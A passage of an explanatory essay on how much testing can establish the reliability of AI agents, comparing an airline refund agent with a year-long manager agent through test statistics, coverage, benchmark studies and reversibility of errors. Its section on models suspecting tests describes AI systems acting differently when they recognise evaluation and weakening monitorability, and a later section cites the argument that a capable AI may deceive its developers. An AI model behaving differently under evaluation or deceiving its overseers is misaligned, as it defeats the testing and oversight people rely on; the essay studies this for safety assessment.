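which reaches 95 per cent after about 7,500 tests. An engineer who started out 70 per cent sure of a faultless system would need about 21,000. The rule of three, which uses no prior grounds, requires 30,000. (The two methods define confidence differently, so the comparison is rough.)

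Bloomfield and Rushby consider an engineer who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults and then sees it run for n hours without a failure. The engineer can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Even with the least favourable prior, the chance of getting through them is about 96 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the person who knew nothing. But the tests contribute little to the 96 per cent, because the engineer was already 95 per cent sure.

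Such grounds are scarce for the opaque general model behind the airline agents. Salako and Zhao state that nobody can expect driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults. An engineer might still have reason to believe that a model's failure probability is low, but most of the evidence would come from more tests. Engineers can have better grounds for trusting the ordinary code around the model. If a short program enforces the 500-euro refund limit, they can read it and become nearly certain that it works.

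### What the tests cost for each agent

The refund agent doesn't have to be as reliable as an aircraft, and it is also easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli note that testing can be much easier if a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run through them quickly. They calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft standard would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They doubt that this would often help, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. The refund agent, however, spends only minutes on a case, and testers can run many copies at once.

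Testers could also run many copies of the manager agent, but each test would last a year. The table assumes 1,000 copies of each agent running continuously.

| Claim about one job, at 95 per cent confidence | Clean tests needed | Refund agent, 5 minutes a test | Manager agent, 1 year a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 minutes | 3 years |
| Fails less than once in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 hours | 300 years |
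| Fails less than once in a million | 3 million | 10 days | 3,000 years |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the manager agent does far more in one job. Suppose the refund agent handles 200,000 requests a year, and the airline wants a 99.9 per cent chance of a year without a wrong payment. The agent can fail at most about once in 200 million requests, so the testers need 600 million failure-free tests. With 1,000 copies, that takes nearly six years, which is longer than the three years in the manager agent's first row.

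The refund agent is easier to test mainly because its owners don't need it to go a whole year without an error. Wrong refunds cost a few hundred euros each and don't affect other cases, so the airline can accept a low failure rate per request. If one bad decision by the manager agent can ruin the customer business, the airline needs a claim that no such decision will happen all year. To that extent, the premise about testing depends on the premise about whether errors can be undone.

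Testers might divide the manager agent's year of work into separate decisions and test those. If it makes 50,000 decisions in a year, and the chance of a disastrous one should be below 1 in 1,000 for the year, the chance of disaster in each decision must be below about 1 in 50 million. That requires 150 million failure-free tests, which may be feasible if each takes a minute.

But this calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, and the manager agent's aren't. What it does about fares in October depends on the notes it wrote in March and on how customers reacted to its summer advertising. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimate a language model's chance of getting through a given number of future tasks without failure in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method covers only tasks that each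 start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that agents with memory need a different kind of reliability model. The refund agent fits this restriction almost exactly. For agents in general, Zhao suggests that one test may have to be a complete mission.

### What testers have managed so far

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed how far testing can go with a small, repeatable task. They turned school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each version, and used up to a million samples per estimate. To save computing time, they drew the samples from a stored pool of answers instead of generating new ones.

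On one template, the three models failed in 0.025, 0.033 and 0.061 per cent of cases. All three would probably have scored perfectly on an ordinary benchmark with a few hundred questions. Where a model had no failures in a million samples, the researchers could conclude only that its failure rate was below 5.3 in a million, or about 1 in 190,000. This limit is higher than the 3 in a million given by the rule of three because they used a stricter confidence level.

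The failures were also far from random. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82 per cent of one model's failures came from versions in which two sevenths of the balls were blue. The model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24. Voting over repeated answers removed many occasional slips but not the mistakes the model made nearly every time, which is the problem with voting programs on a smaller scale.

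Kim and colleagues used this clustering to test more efficiently. Their search procedure learned which numbers caused failures, sampled those more often and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. This cut the number of samples needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 in the best case, but by less than 10 in most cases.

The result is encouraging for the refund agent, whose cases are also short and repeatable, although refund disputes vary much more than a maths template. It doesn't help much with the manager agent, because the search took ten rounds of at least 500 samples each. That would mean at least 5,000 year-long runs before the method saved any. The search also needs some failures to learn from, so the rule of three still applies to an agent that never fails in the tests.

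There are far fewer tests of longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Failing half the time is a far higher failure rate than one in 1,000. A time horizon also measures whether a model can do a task, not whether it does so safely.

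For a safety claim, the number of tests matters more than the length of the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses METR's results on 228 tasks. Even if a model passed all 228 and they were a random sample of its future work, the rule of three would show only that it fails less than about 1.3 per cent of the time. Few of the tasks are long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, described the estimated time horizon of one leading model in March 2026 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the uncertainty partly to the small number of very long tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

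An AI can often finish a task much faster than a person, so a year of management might take it only a few days of computing. But the manager agent also has to wait to see the effects of its decisions, such as whether passengers come back the summer after a fare increase. Testers could simulate the passengers and run the year quickly, but the results would then depend on how well the simulation matched real customers.

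### Whether wide use can replace testing

A defender of general systems could argue that this comparison is backwards. A widely used general model might handle 100 million conversations a day, so it would pass the 3 million mark in about 45 minutes. A specialised refund tool at a small airline with 200 requests a day would need 41 years. On this view, general models are the best-tested AIs because so many people use them for so many things, and narrow tools with few users are more worrying.

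The objection is right that the scope of a job doesn't determine how much evidence exists about the system doing it. There may be very little evidence about a rarely used tool. And if 500 airlines use the same refund agent, they can pool their records and learn much more about it than any one airline could alone. But 3 million conversations count as 3 million tests only if they involve the same system, are independent of one another and resemble the work it will do next.

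Developers keep replacing the system. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the model behind the manager agent would have several successors before its first test year ended. Even with the same model, changing the instructions, the filters or the documents the agent consults can alter its behaviour. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Engineers can carry evidence over from an old version to a new one, but they need a good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. A higher average score isn't enough, because the new model may fail on something the old one handled well.

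Conversations can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a storm cancels 20 flights and 2,000 passengers ask for refunds. Passengers on the same flight share one flight record, so if the agent reads it correctly for one of them, it will probably do so for the rest. Even if the agent handles all 2,000 requests without a failure, the airline may not have much more evidence than 20 independent tests would give.

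Salako and Zhao show that when tests may not be independent, passing more of them can eventually lower confidence in a system. They consider an engineer who is 75 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but who suspects that the tests may be linked. Failure-free tests at first raise the engineer's confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, but eventually further ones lower it. By then, even a good system with a small failure probability should have failed, so the lack of failures begins to suggest that the tests are all alike or too easy. If the engineer has grounds to believe that the system may be perfect, confidence doesn't fall, but it still levels off. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that the system is perfect and sees a 10 per cent chance that the tests are linked can never get above about 88 per cent confidence by this method, however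 many tests the system passes.

Finally, a model's success rate depends on what each user asks it to do. Zhao mentions an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine tenths of a user's questions were the easier kind, the model would succeed about 87 per cent of the time. If only one tenth were, it would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. So millions of successful conversations about recipes and homework are weak evidence that a model can tell a refundable fare from a non-refundable one.

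All three problems are easier to handle with the refund agent. Its owners can freeze one version for a few weeks, count the storm as 20 cases, and check that other airlines' passengers make much the same requests as their own. If 1,000 airlines each ran the manager agent for a year without a disaster, those 1,000 test years would be enough to show only that its failure rate was below about 0.3 per cent a year. The airlines would also share the same model and buy fuel in the same market, so if the price of fuel doubled, all 1,000 agents might make the same mistake in the same week, and real businesses would bear the losses.

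## How much of an agent's behaviour tests can cover

The test counts in the last section are right only if testers know which situations the agent will meet and how often. Testers seldom know this, and when they don't, the number of tests matters less than which situations the tests leave out.

### The share of use that nobody sampled

Suppose an airline tests its refund agent on 100,000 requests in English, and the agent makes no mistakes. After release, 2 per cent of requests arrive in Portuguese. The tests give no direct evidence about how the agent will handle those requests.

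Let u be the share of real use that consists of situations the testers never sampled. Then:

failure probability = (1 − u) × (failure rate in sampled situations) + u × (failure rate in unsampled situations)

More tests of the sampled kind can bring the first failure rate close to zero, but they leave the second unknown. The second could be as high as 1, so the worst-case failure probability is at least u. For this airline, u is 2 per cent, and another million tests in English would not lower it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy in the same way.

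The worst case is usually too pessimistic, since an agent that handles English requests well will probably handle many Portuguese ones. But a strict safety claim needs stronger support than that. To fail less than once in 100,000 requests overall, the agent would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 2,000 Portuguese requests, and the airline would need some reason to believe the failure rate is that low.

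The rule of three avoids this problem if the tests are a random sample of real use. It then holds even if no two requests are alike, because common failures would have turned up in the sample. Testers rarely have such a sample, because they write many tests themselves or take them from old records. In that case, u includes everything their selection method could never have picked.

Testers often know the operational profile only roughly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with this by sorting requests into classes and giving each class a range of possible shares instead of one figure. In effect, the method adds a few imaginary requests to the usage log, which could belong to any class. If testers add two imaginary requests to a log of 198 that contains no agency tickets, the possible share of agency tickets ranges from 0 to 1 per cent (2 in 200). An agent that gets 1 in 10 agency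 tickets wrong might therefore fail on up to 1 in 1,000 requests because of a class missing from the log.

An airline has years of refund requests to learn from, but it has no comparable log for the manager agent, because the agent's own decisions partly determine the situations it will face. If the agent starts selling package holidays in May, it will have to settle hotel disputes in July, which nobody at the airline has ever done.

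### Estimating what the tests missed

Testers can't list the situations they failed to think of, but they can estimate how often such situations will come up. According to the statistician I. J. Good, who published the method in 1953, Alan Turing developed it during the Second World War while breaking the Enigma cipher. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they find will belong to a new species. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where a new "species" is a kind of program behaviour that no test has triggered yet. The Good-Turing estimate is:

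u ≈ (number of kinds of situation that occurred exactly once) / (number of tests)

If a kind of test occurs exactly once in the set, removing that test leaves no others of its kind. The formula therefore gives the share of tests that would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next real request is in almost the same position as a removed test, so this share estimates the chance that the request will be of a new kind.

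Suppose testers draw 10,000 past refund requests at random and sort them by reason, type of fare and method of payment. If 60 kinds occur exactly once, about 60/10,000 of future requests, or 0.6 per cent, will be of a kind that the tests missed. An error bound quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the margin at about 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. With a full year's 200,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points. (The bound holds for any distribution of requests, so the actual error will often be smaller.)

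If testers sort 1,000 of the manager agent's decisions from trial runs by subject, customers affected and market conditions, and 400 kinds occur only once, the estimate is 40 per cent. If they instead treat a whole year as one situation and run ten different years, every kind occurs once and the estimate is 100 per cent.

These results depend heavily on how testers define a kind. If they sort refund requests only into "cancelled", "delayed" and "other", u will be near zero, and if they count every difference in wording as a new kind, it will be near 100 per cent. Pal and colleagues showed this with recordings of people's movements. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the body gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. Each step raised the share of use with too few examples. When they divided the recordings still more finely, about 95 per cent of use fell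 into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, although a sample that small would leave most diagnoses with few cases anyway.

A useful kind groups cases similar enough that success on one is evidence about the others. The fare rules give testers a good start on defining such kinds for refunds, but nobody has an equivalent for a year of management. The estimate also covers only the kinds that a random sample missed by chance. If the airline opens its first transatlantic route next month, testers can't tell from last year's requests how many new kinds it will bring.

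*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) counts kinds of failure instead of kinds of situation. Developers can repair, or at least plan for, the failures they have seen, so they most need to know how often a new kind will appear. The researchers took about 5,000 recorded sessions in which people worked with coding agents, used language models to pick out the sessions with failures, and grouped the failures into 538 kinds. They then repeatedly drew sessions at random to see how quickly the number of unseen kinds fell.

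At the start, about 15 per cent of sessions contained a kind of failure not yet seen. Testers needed 3,045 sessions on average before they could say with 95 per cent confidence that this share was below 10 per cent. Their bound remained valid even if they checked it after every session and stopped as soon as it was low enough, which an ordinary confidence bound would not. When an automatic judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the agent had to complete 8,943.

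A one-in-ten chance of a new kind of failure is a weak guarantee after 3,000 sessions. Refund errors would probably fall into fewer kinds than coding errors, so this chance should drop faster for the refund agent. Li and colleagues constructed an unfavourable case in which 5 per cent of sessions fail and every failure is of a new kind, so the chance of a new kind stays at 5 per cent however long testing goes on. The manager agent could come close to this case if most of its serious mistakes depend on circumstances that never recur. The method also ignores severity, so a spelling mistake and a ruinous contract each count as one failure.

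Testers can reduce u as well as estimate it. If the refund agent passes every unfamiliar kind of request to a member of staff, it no longer handles those requests itself. An operational design domain, which states the conditions a system may work in, serves the same purpose. The manager agent could limit its work in this way only by giving up much of its job.

### What coverage means in ordinary software

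Coverage is the share of relevant situations or behaviours that a set of tests has exercised. Engineers can measure an ordinary program's coverage against its source code.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that occurred in at least one test. Suppose the program contains the line "if the passenger is a member, restore the bonus points". A single test with a member runs the whole line, but full branch coverage also requires a test with a non-member.

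Neither measure shows whether the tests would detect a mistake. To find out, engineers plant small errors in copies of the program and calculate the share of faulty copies that fail a test, called the mutation score. If an engineer changes the refund limit from "above 500 euros" to "500 euros or above", only a test with a refund of exactly 500 euros will detect the error.

Testers can also cover combinations of inputs. Ten yes-or-no facts about a booking combine in 1,024 ways. If each fault involves at most two of these facts, testers only need to try every combination of values for each pair of facts, and six well-chosen tests can do that.

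Gaps in test coverage show engineers which code hasn't been tested, though full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. Coverage measures work for the ordinary code around a model but hardly at all for the model itself. A language model performs much the same calculations whatever the request, so one question about the weather could run nearly all of its code. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as recording which of the model's artificial neurons become active, but Richard and colleagues consider them imperfect and hard to interpret.

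### Why an agent's behaviour is hard to divide up

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that testers should examine an agent's whole trajectory, meaning the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Many failures are visible only there. For example, the refund agent might pay the right amount to the right card after opening three other passengers' bookings by mistake. A misreading in the first step can also distort every later step and become noticeable only at the end.

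If an agent chooses among b actions at each of k steps, it can produce bᵏ different sequences. Five actions over six steps allow 15,625 sequences, and testers could try them all. Huo and colleagues note that coding agents often take more than 40 steps to fix a reported problem. Five actions over 40 steps allow about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences. If the manager agent makes 50,000 decisions in a year, with only two options each time, the number of possible sequences has more than 15,000 digits.

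Testing is less difficult than these numbers suggest, because most differences between sequences are trivial. It rarely matters whether the refund agent reads the fare rules before or after the flight record. Ordinary programs also accept far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers group the inputs that the program should treat alike and test one or two from each group.

Richard and colleagues describe the problem with agents as "less a larger input space than weaker specifiability". Testers don't know which cases belong in the same class. Richard and colleagues imagine a military system that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit going from one support area to another. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it goes into action. A tester who sorts the proposals by type would put both under "unit reassignments", check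 one and assume the other was fine.

Testers could misread the manager agent's fare increases in the same way. In a log, an 8 per cent rise on a beach route looks almost identical to an 8 per cent rise on the island route, whose passengers have no other way to reach a hospital. To put the two in different classes, a tester must already know what makes a fare increase unacceptable, and nobody could write down that part of the specification in advance.

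This makes the testing premise depend partly on the specification premise. The refund agent would be fairly easy to cover with tests even if it received a million different requests, as long as the fare rules sorted them into a few hundred classes. An agent with only a dozen actions could be hard to cover if nobody could tell which uses of those actions were alike. The length of the job still matters, because earlier decisions have more chances to affect later ones in a long run, but on this view it isn't the main obstacle.

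Richard and colleagues suggest that testers define classes of acceptable trajectories, which limit the order of steps and the changes the agent may make, and sample from those classes. For example, the refund agent might have to check the passenger's name before opening a booking. The manager agent could have similar limits, such as a legal review before every contract, but it could respect all of them and still set disastrous fares.

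Agents also choose some of their own inputs. Testers might change the fuel price between two trial runs to see how the manager agent responds. If the agent also reads different market reports in each run, they can't easily tell whether the price or the reports changed its decisions. The refund agent reads the same three records each time, plus whatever the passenger wrote.

### What existing tests reach

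In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how thoroughly developers test the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out its tool calls, manages its memory and enforces its limits. In the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output, the developers' tests ran 44 per cent of the lines on average and detected 34 per cent of planted errors.

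The researchers then took a random sample of 700 decision points in this code and checked whether the tests had produced every possible outcome. They had for only 26 per cent, and half of the decision points had never run in any test. The results varied with the kind of information that the code had to examine:

| Information examined at the decision point | Decision points with every outcome tested |
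|---|---|
| Arguments for a tool call, such as an amount to pay | 43.42% |
| Context that the agent has built up during its work | 21.71% |
| Feedback from tools and surroundings | 20.57% |
| Free-form content written by the model | 17.71% |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool arguments are easier to cover because they have a stated format and a limited range of values. Free-form content has no such limits, and context depends on everything that happened earlier. Half of the policy checks, which often return yes or no, were fully tested. This was the highest share of any category, compared with 14 per cent for code that coordinates an agent's work.

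This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise, because it compares bounded and unbounded information within the same ten agents. But it shows how much developers have tested, and they could test more. The tests for one agent, Kimi Code, covered 93 per cent of the relevant lines, helped by reusable tools that imitate realistic model output. Xiong and colleagues also built a test generator that found 122 faults in the current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. However, it detected 43 of 250 known past faults, while the best rival tool detected two.

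Some agent systems have a fixed structure whose parts testers can count. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, list a system's agents, the tools each may or may not use, and which agents may hand work to which others. One of their examples, an airline service with agents that direct requests, answer common questions and change seats, has only 13 items to cover. Across ten such systems, their generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 hand-offs. When they tried to provoke forbidden tool uses, they succeeded in 23 of 248 cases.

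The refund agent would suit this method well because it has few tools and hands work only to staff. The manager agent can start other agents and change code, so a list of connections that testers made in January might be out of date by February. Even if tests covered the whole list, they would only show that every connection had worked at least once. As Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out, they wouldn't guarantee that the agents' decisions were correct or safe.

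Tests can also leave out much of an agent's written instructions. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) studied "skills", which are reusable instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. It split each skill into separate rules, each with a condition and a required action. One rule requires an agent to use spreadsheet formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. A test covers this rule only if the agent adds such values, whether or not it uses formulas to do so.

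In a public benchmark, five combinations of agent and model covered between 38.66 and 45.51 per cent of these rules on average, so more than half of the documented behaviour went untested. A language model judged whether each rule was covered, and it agreed with people in 89 per cent of the cases compared. Testers could close that gap for the refund agent by going through the specification clause by clause. The manager agent's written rules would cover only a small part of its work, so testing every rule would still leave most of that work untested.

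Safety benchmarks have gaps too. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them in 12 simulated environments. The researchers wrote rules to prevent the unsafe behaviour that each benchmark could detect, and gave those rules to the agents. They then generated new situations with the same tools, and in more than 20 per cent of these the agents still behaved unsafely. The researchers designed the situations to find failures, and their main experiments used small, older models, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in real use. But it shows that an agent can follow every rule drawn from a benchmark and still have many ways to do harm. The researchers kept finding more of these as they generated more situations, and they describe the space of unsafe interactions as unbounded.

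Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough. Developers rely on their own judgement, for instance by choosing unusual cases or setting an acceptable failure rate. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on checking agents and found that 105 were mainly about behaviour in tasks, but only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time. An airline that wanted to test an agent that would work as a manager for a year would most need the second kind of research.

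### Reliability on structured and open-ended tasks

One successful test doesn't fully cover even a single situation if the agent might fail the next time. In the study that reported errors in τ-bench's airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues also measured agents' reliability on two very different sets of tasks. They ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

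The first set was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, which resemble the refund agent's work. The second was 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that may require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason through several steps. The overall reliability score combined consistency between runs, robustness to changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results.

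Over two years of new models, accuracy improved greatly, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others. The consistency measure gives a task a score of 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs, but only 0.36 if it solves it in four. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording, so a test of "cancel my subscription" might not cover "end my plan".

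Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure. They add that other factors, such as benchmark difficulty or how they ran the tests, may also have contributed. They used a different harness for each benchmark, for example, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

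GAIA tasks are also open-ended only in a weak sense. The agent has considerable freedom in how it works, but each task ends when it gives its answer. Both benchmarks therefore test task-bounded AI as defined here. Comparing them suggests that freedom of method alone may make reliability harder, but it can't show what happens when an agent also chooses its own goals for a year.

The results aren't entirely reassuring for the refund agent either. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare, but the most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds.

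### When a model suspects a test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in real use much as it does in tests. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, no test has sampled its behaviour in real use, and in the worst case u is 100 per cent.

Test results can mislead in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it knows it is being evaluated, or badly because it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. Monitoring the models closely may not resolve the uncertainty either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that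 several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on the suspicion. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which models' ability to detect a test seemed partly independent of their tendency to change behaviour because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure. Signs that a model suspected a test therefore don't prove that the results are wrong, but testers need some evidence that the suspicion didn't affect the results before relying on them.

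This problem probably affects the refund agent less, because its testers can make a test almost identical to real work. They can replay last month's requests word for word with copies of the actual bookings. They can also let the agent decide live requests while staff make the real payments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives indirect support for this approach. It found that Beam, a language model, said it might be in a test about as often during safety evaluations as during ordinary use, except in one evaluation, where testers tried to get the model to break its rules. But the report warns that a model may suspect a test without saying so.

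The exception matters for the refund agent too. Skilled fraud is rare in ordinary requests, so testers have to invent examples, which may look more like tests than real fraud would. Both airline agents also run on the same model, so any tendency to behave differently under test could affect either one.

The manager agent would have many more clues that it was being tested. To test it without risking the business, the airline would have to simulate customers, rivals and suppliers for a whole year. The agent might notice that the fuel price doesn't match the news, or that hundreds of customers write in the same style. A single inconsistency could affect the rest of the test, because the agent could record it in its notes in February and still be acting on it in November.

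## Whether errors can be undone

How much testing each airline agent needs depends partly on the third premise, that an open-ended system's errors are harder to undo or contain.

If owners can recover from an error, they need less confidence before they deploy a system, because being wrong does less harm. They can also keep learning after deployment, because they will survive the failures that real use reveals. If they can't recover, they need all their confidence in advance, and most of it has to come from tests, analysis and simulations.

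### What recovery requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. Applied to the two airline agents, the classes might look like this:

| Class | Refund agent | Manager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reads a booking | Reads a market report |
| Exactly restorable | Edits an internal case note | Edits a draft of the website |
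| Compensable at an acceptable cost | Wrongly refuses a refund, which staff pay a week later | Overcharges customers, who get the difference back |
| Hard to recover from | Pays an impostor | Ends a contract with a good supplier |
| Irreversible | Shows a passenger's itinerary to a stranger | Emails a false safety warning to every customer |

Undoing an action exactly has three requirements: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore the earlier state without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, an agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it still know what it said.

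By this standard, revealing a passenger's travel plans to a violent former partner would be a worse error for the refund agent than a wrong payment of 500 euros. The payment limit does not protect against it.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi erased work that other people had added in the meantime by restoring the original state exactly. This matters more for a long job. If the manager agent misclassifies business travellers in February and no one notices until November, nine months of fares and advertising may depend on the mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs can always be rolled back, but its effects on the world can be only partly undone. The airline could restore the manager agent's notes from January, but that would not bring back the customers who have left since then.

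Owners can also limit the damage from an error they can't reverse, by containing it or noticing it early. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent pay 500 euros too much on one request in 20. At 200,000 requests a year, that costs the airline about 13,700 euros a day. It loses about 96,000 euros if it notices after a week and 411,000 if it notices after a month. A daily limit on total payments would contain the loss even if nobody noticed the error.

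Bloomfield and Rushby likewise distinguish safe failures, such as a train breaking down and stopping, from unsafe ones, such as a train crashing. The refund agent can usually fail safely by passing a case to staff, an option the manager agent lacks.

### Starting small

If early failures are tolerable, owners don't need all their evidence before they start. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which modest confidence justifies a small first deployment and the record of that deployment justifies a larger one.

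One example is an aircraft system that has to be safe for about a billion flight hours, spread over the working life of every aircraft of that type. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so engineers might need confidence for only 100,000 hours. If they already have strong reason to believe that the system has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets them extrapolate from failure-free operation to about ten times as many hours. They would then need about 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible. The first year's flights provide evidence for the second year, when more aircraft will be flying. If use grew tenfold at each stage, five stages would take the engineers from 10,000 hours to a billion.

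The first passengers accept a higher estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because even the initial risk has to be tolerable. They also report that Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have justified confidence from the start.

Bootstrapping also requires the future to resemble the past. Software updates, security threats and data that builds up inside the system can all break that condition. When something goes wrong, people have to notice it, survive it and correct the cause. Commercial aviation is organised to make this possible. Aircraft must be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a first failure is often a warning that everyone survives. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the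 cause, and regulators can order repairs or ground a whole fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A statistical model by Peter Bishop suggests that finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

The refund agent suits bootstrapping well. Staff could approve its first 1,000 decisions, then let it pay up to 50 euros alone, and raise the limit as its record grows. Nobody understands the model well enough for the airline to have the aircraft engineer's strong prior confidence, but small payments don't require it. If the next stage goes worse than expected, the airline loses some money and lowers the limit again. Disclosures of personal data can't be undone, so the airline would need strong evidence about those from the beginning.

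An airline could start the manager agent on one route, but that trial might not show what would happen at a larger scale, because rivals who ignore a fare cut on one route may start a price war over the same cut on 200. Passengers' reactions can also take a year to show, so an airline that doubled the agent's responsibilities every month would be relying on a record that didn't yet include the results of the agent's earlier decisions.

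### When nobody gets a second attempt

Bloomfield and Rushby use "resilience" to mean the ability to recover from an unsafe failure, for instance by changing the signalling after a train crash. They write that resilience is "not directly applicable" to systems whose risks are existential or irreversible. It can still help people detect early warnings and near misses, so they can impose controls before such a system reaches a critical stage.

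Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI presents this problem in its most extreme form. He thinks people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to correct it. People can experiment on weaker systems first, but he expects some problems to appear only in a system that is already dangerous. For example, an AI may start to deceive its developers only once it is capable enough to see the point of doing so. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and believes people would solve it within a century if they had unlimited retries.

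If he is right, bootstrapping fails because people don't survive a powerful AI's failure, and because safe behaviour by weak systems is weak evidence of how strong ones will behave. His critics can deny either claim. A powerful AI might fail in ways that do serious but limited harm, or capability might grow gradually enough that each generation of systems gives useful warning about the next. The hope of detecting near misses depends on something like this gradual growth.

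The argument is about power rather than open-ended goals, so it supports the third premise less than it might seem to. Yudkowsky also applies it to task-directed AI. He thinks a task large enough to protect the world from other people's dangerous AI would require an AI that is itself dangerous. If a system needs enormous power to complete a bounded task, there is therefore still a critical first attempt.

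### How risk accumulates

Even a very small chance of an irreversible error per action can become a large chance over a long run. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an error, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one irreversible error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

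The refund agent might take 20 actions to settle a case. If the manager agent makes 50,000 decisions a year and each decision requires two actions, it takes 100,000 actions a year.

The comparison is misleading unless it accounts for volume. At 200,000 requests a year, the refund agent takes 4 million actions, 40 times as many as the manager agent. At the same error rate, it would make about 400 irreversible errors a year. Splitting work into short jobs limits how far each of these errors spreads but doesn't reduce their number. The refund agent starts every case afresh, and most of its errors affect one passenger.

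The actions also aren't independent. However they are related, the chance of at least one irreversible error is at least the risk of the most dangerous action and at most the sum of the individual risks. That range is 0.01 to 0.2 per cent for 20 actions, and 0.01 to 100 per cent for 100,000 actions. The low figure would apply if all the errors had the same cause, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent misunderstands consumer law. Most years would then pass without an irreversible error, but in a bad year every action could go wrong.

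The actions also differ in risk. If 99,000 of the manager agent's actions only read data or edit drafts, and the other 1,000 each carry the 1 in 10,000 risk, the risk for the year falls from near certainty to 9.5 per cent. Ten actions with a 1 in 100 risk each would carry about the same total risk, and the board could review all ten in an afternoon. The number of dangerous actions matters more than the length of the run, provided somebody can identify those actions beforehand.

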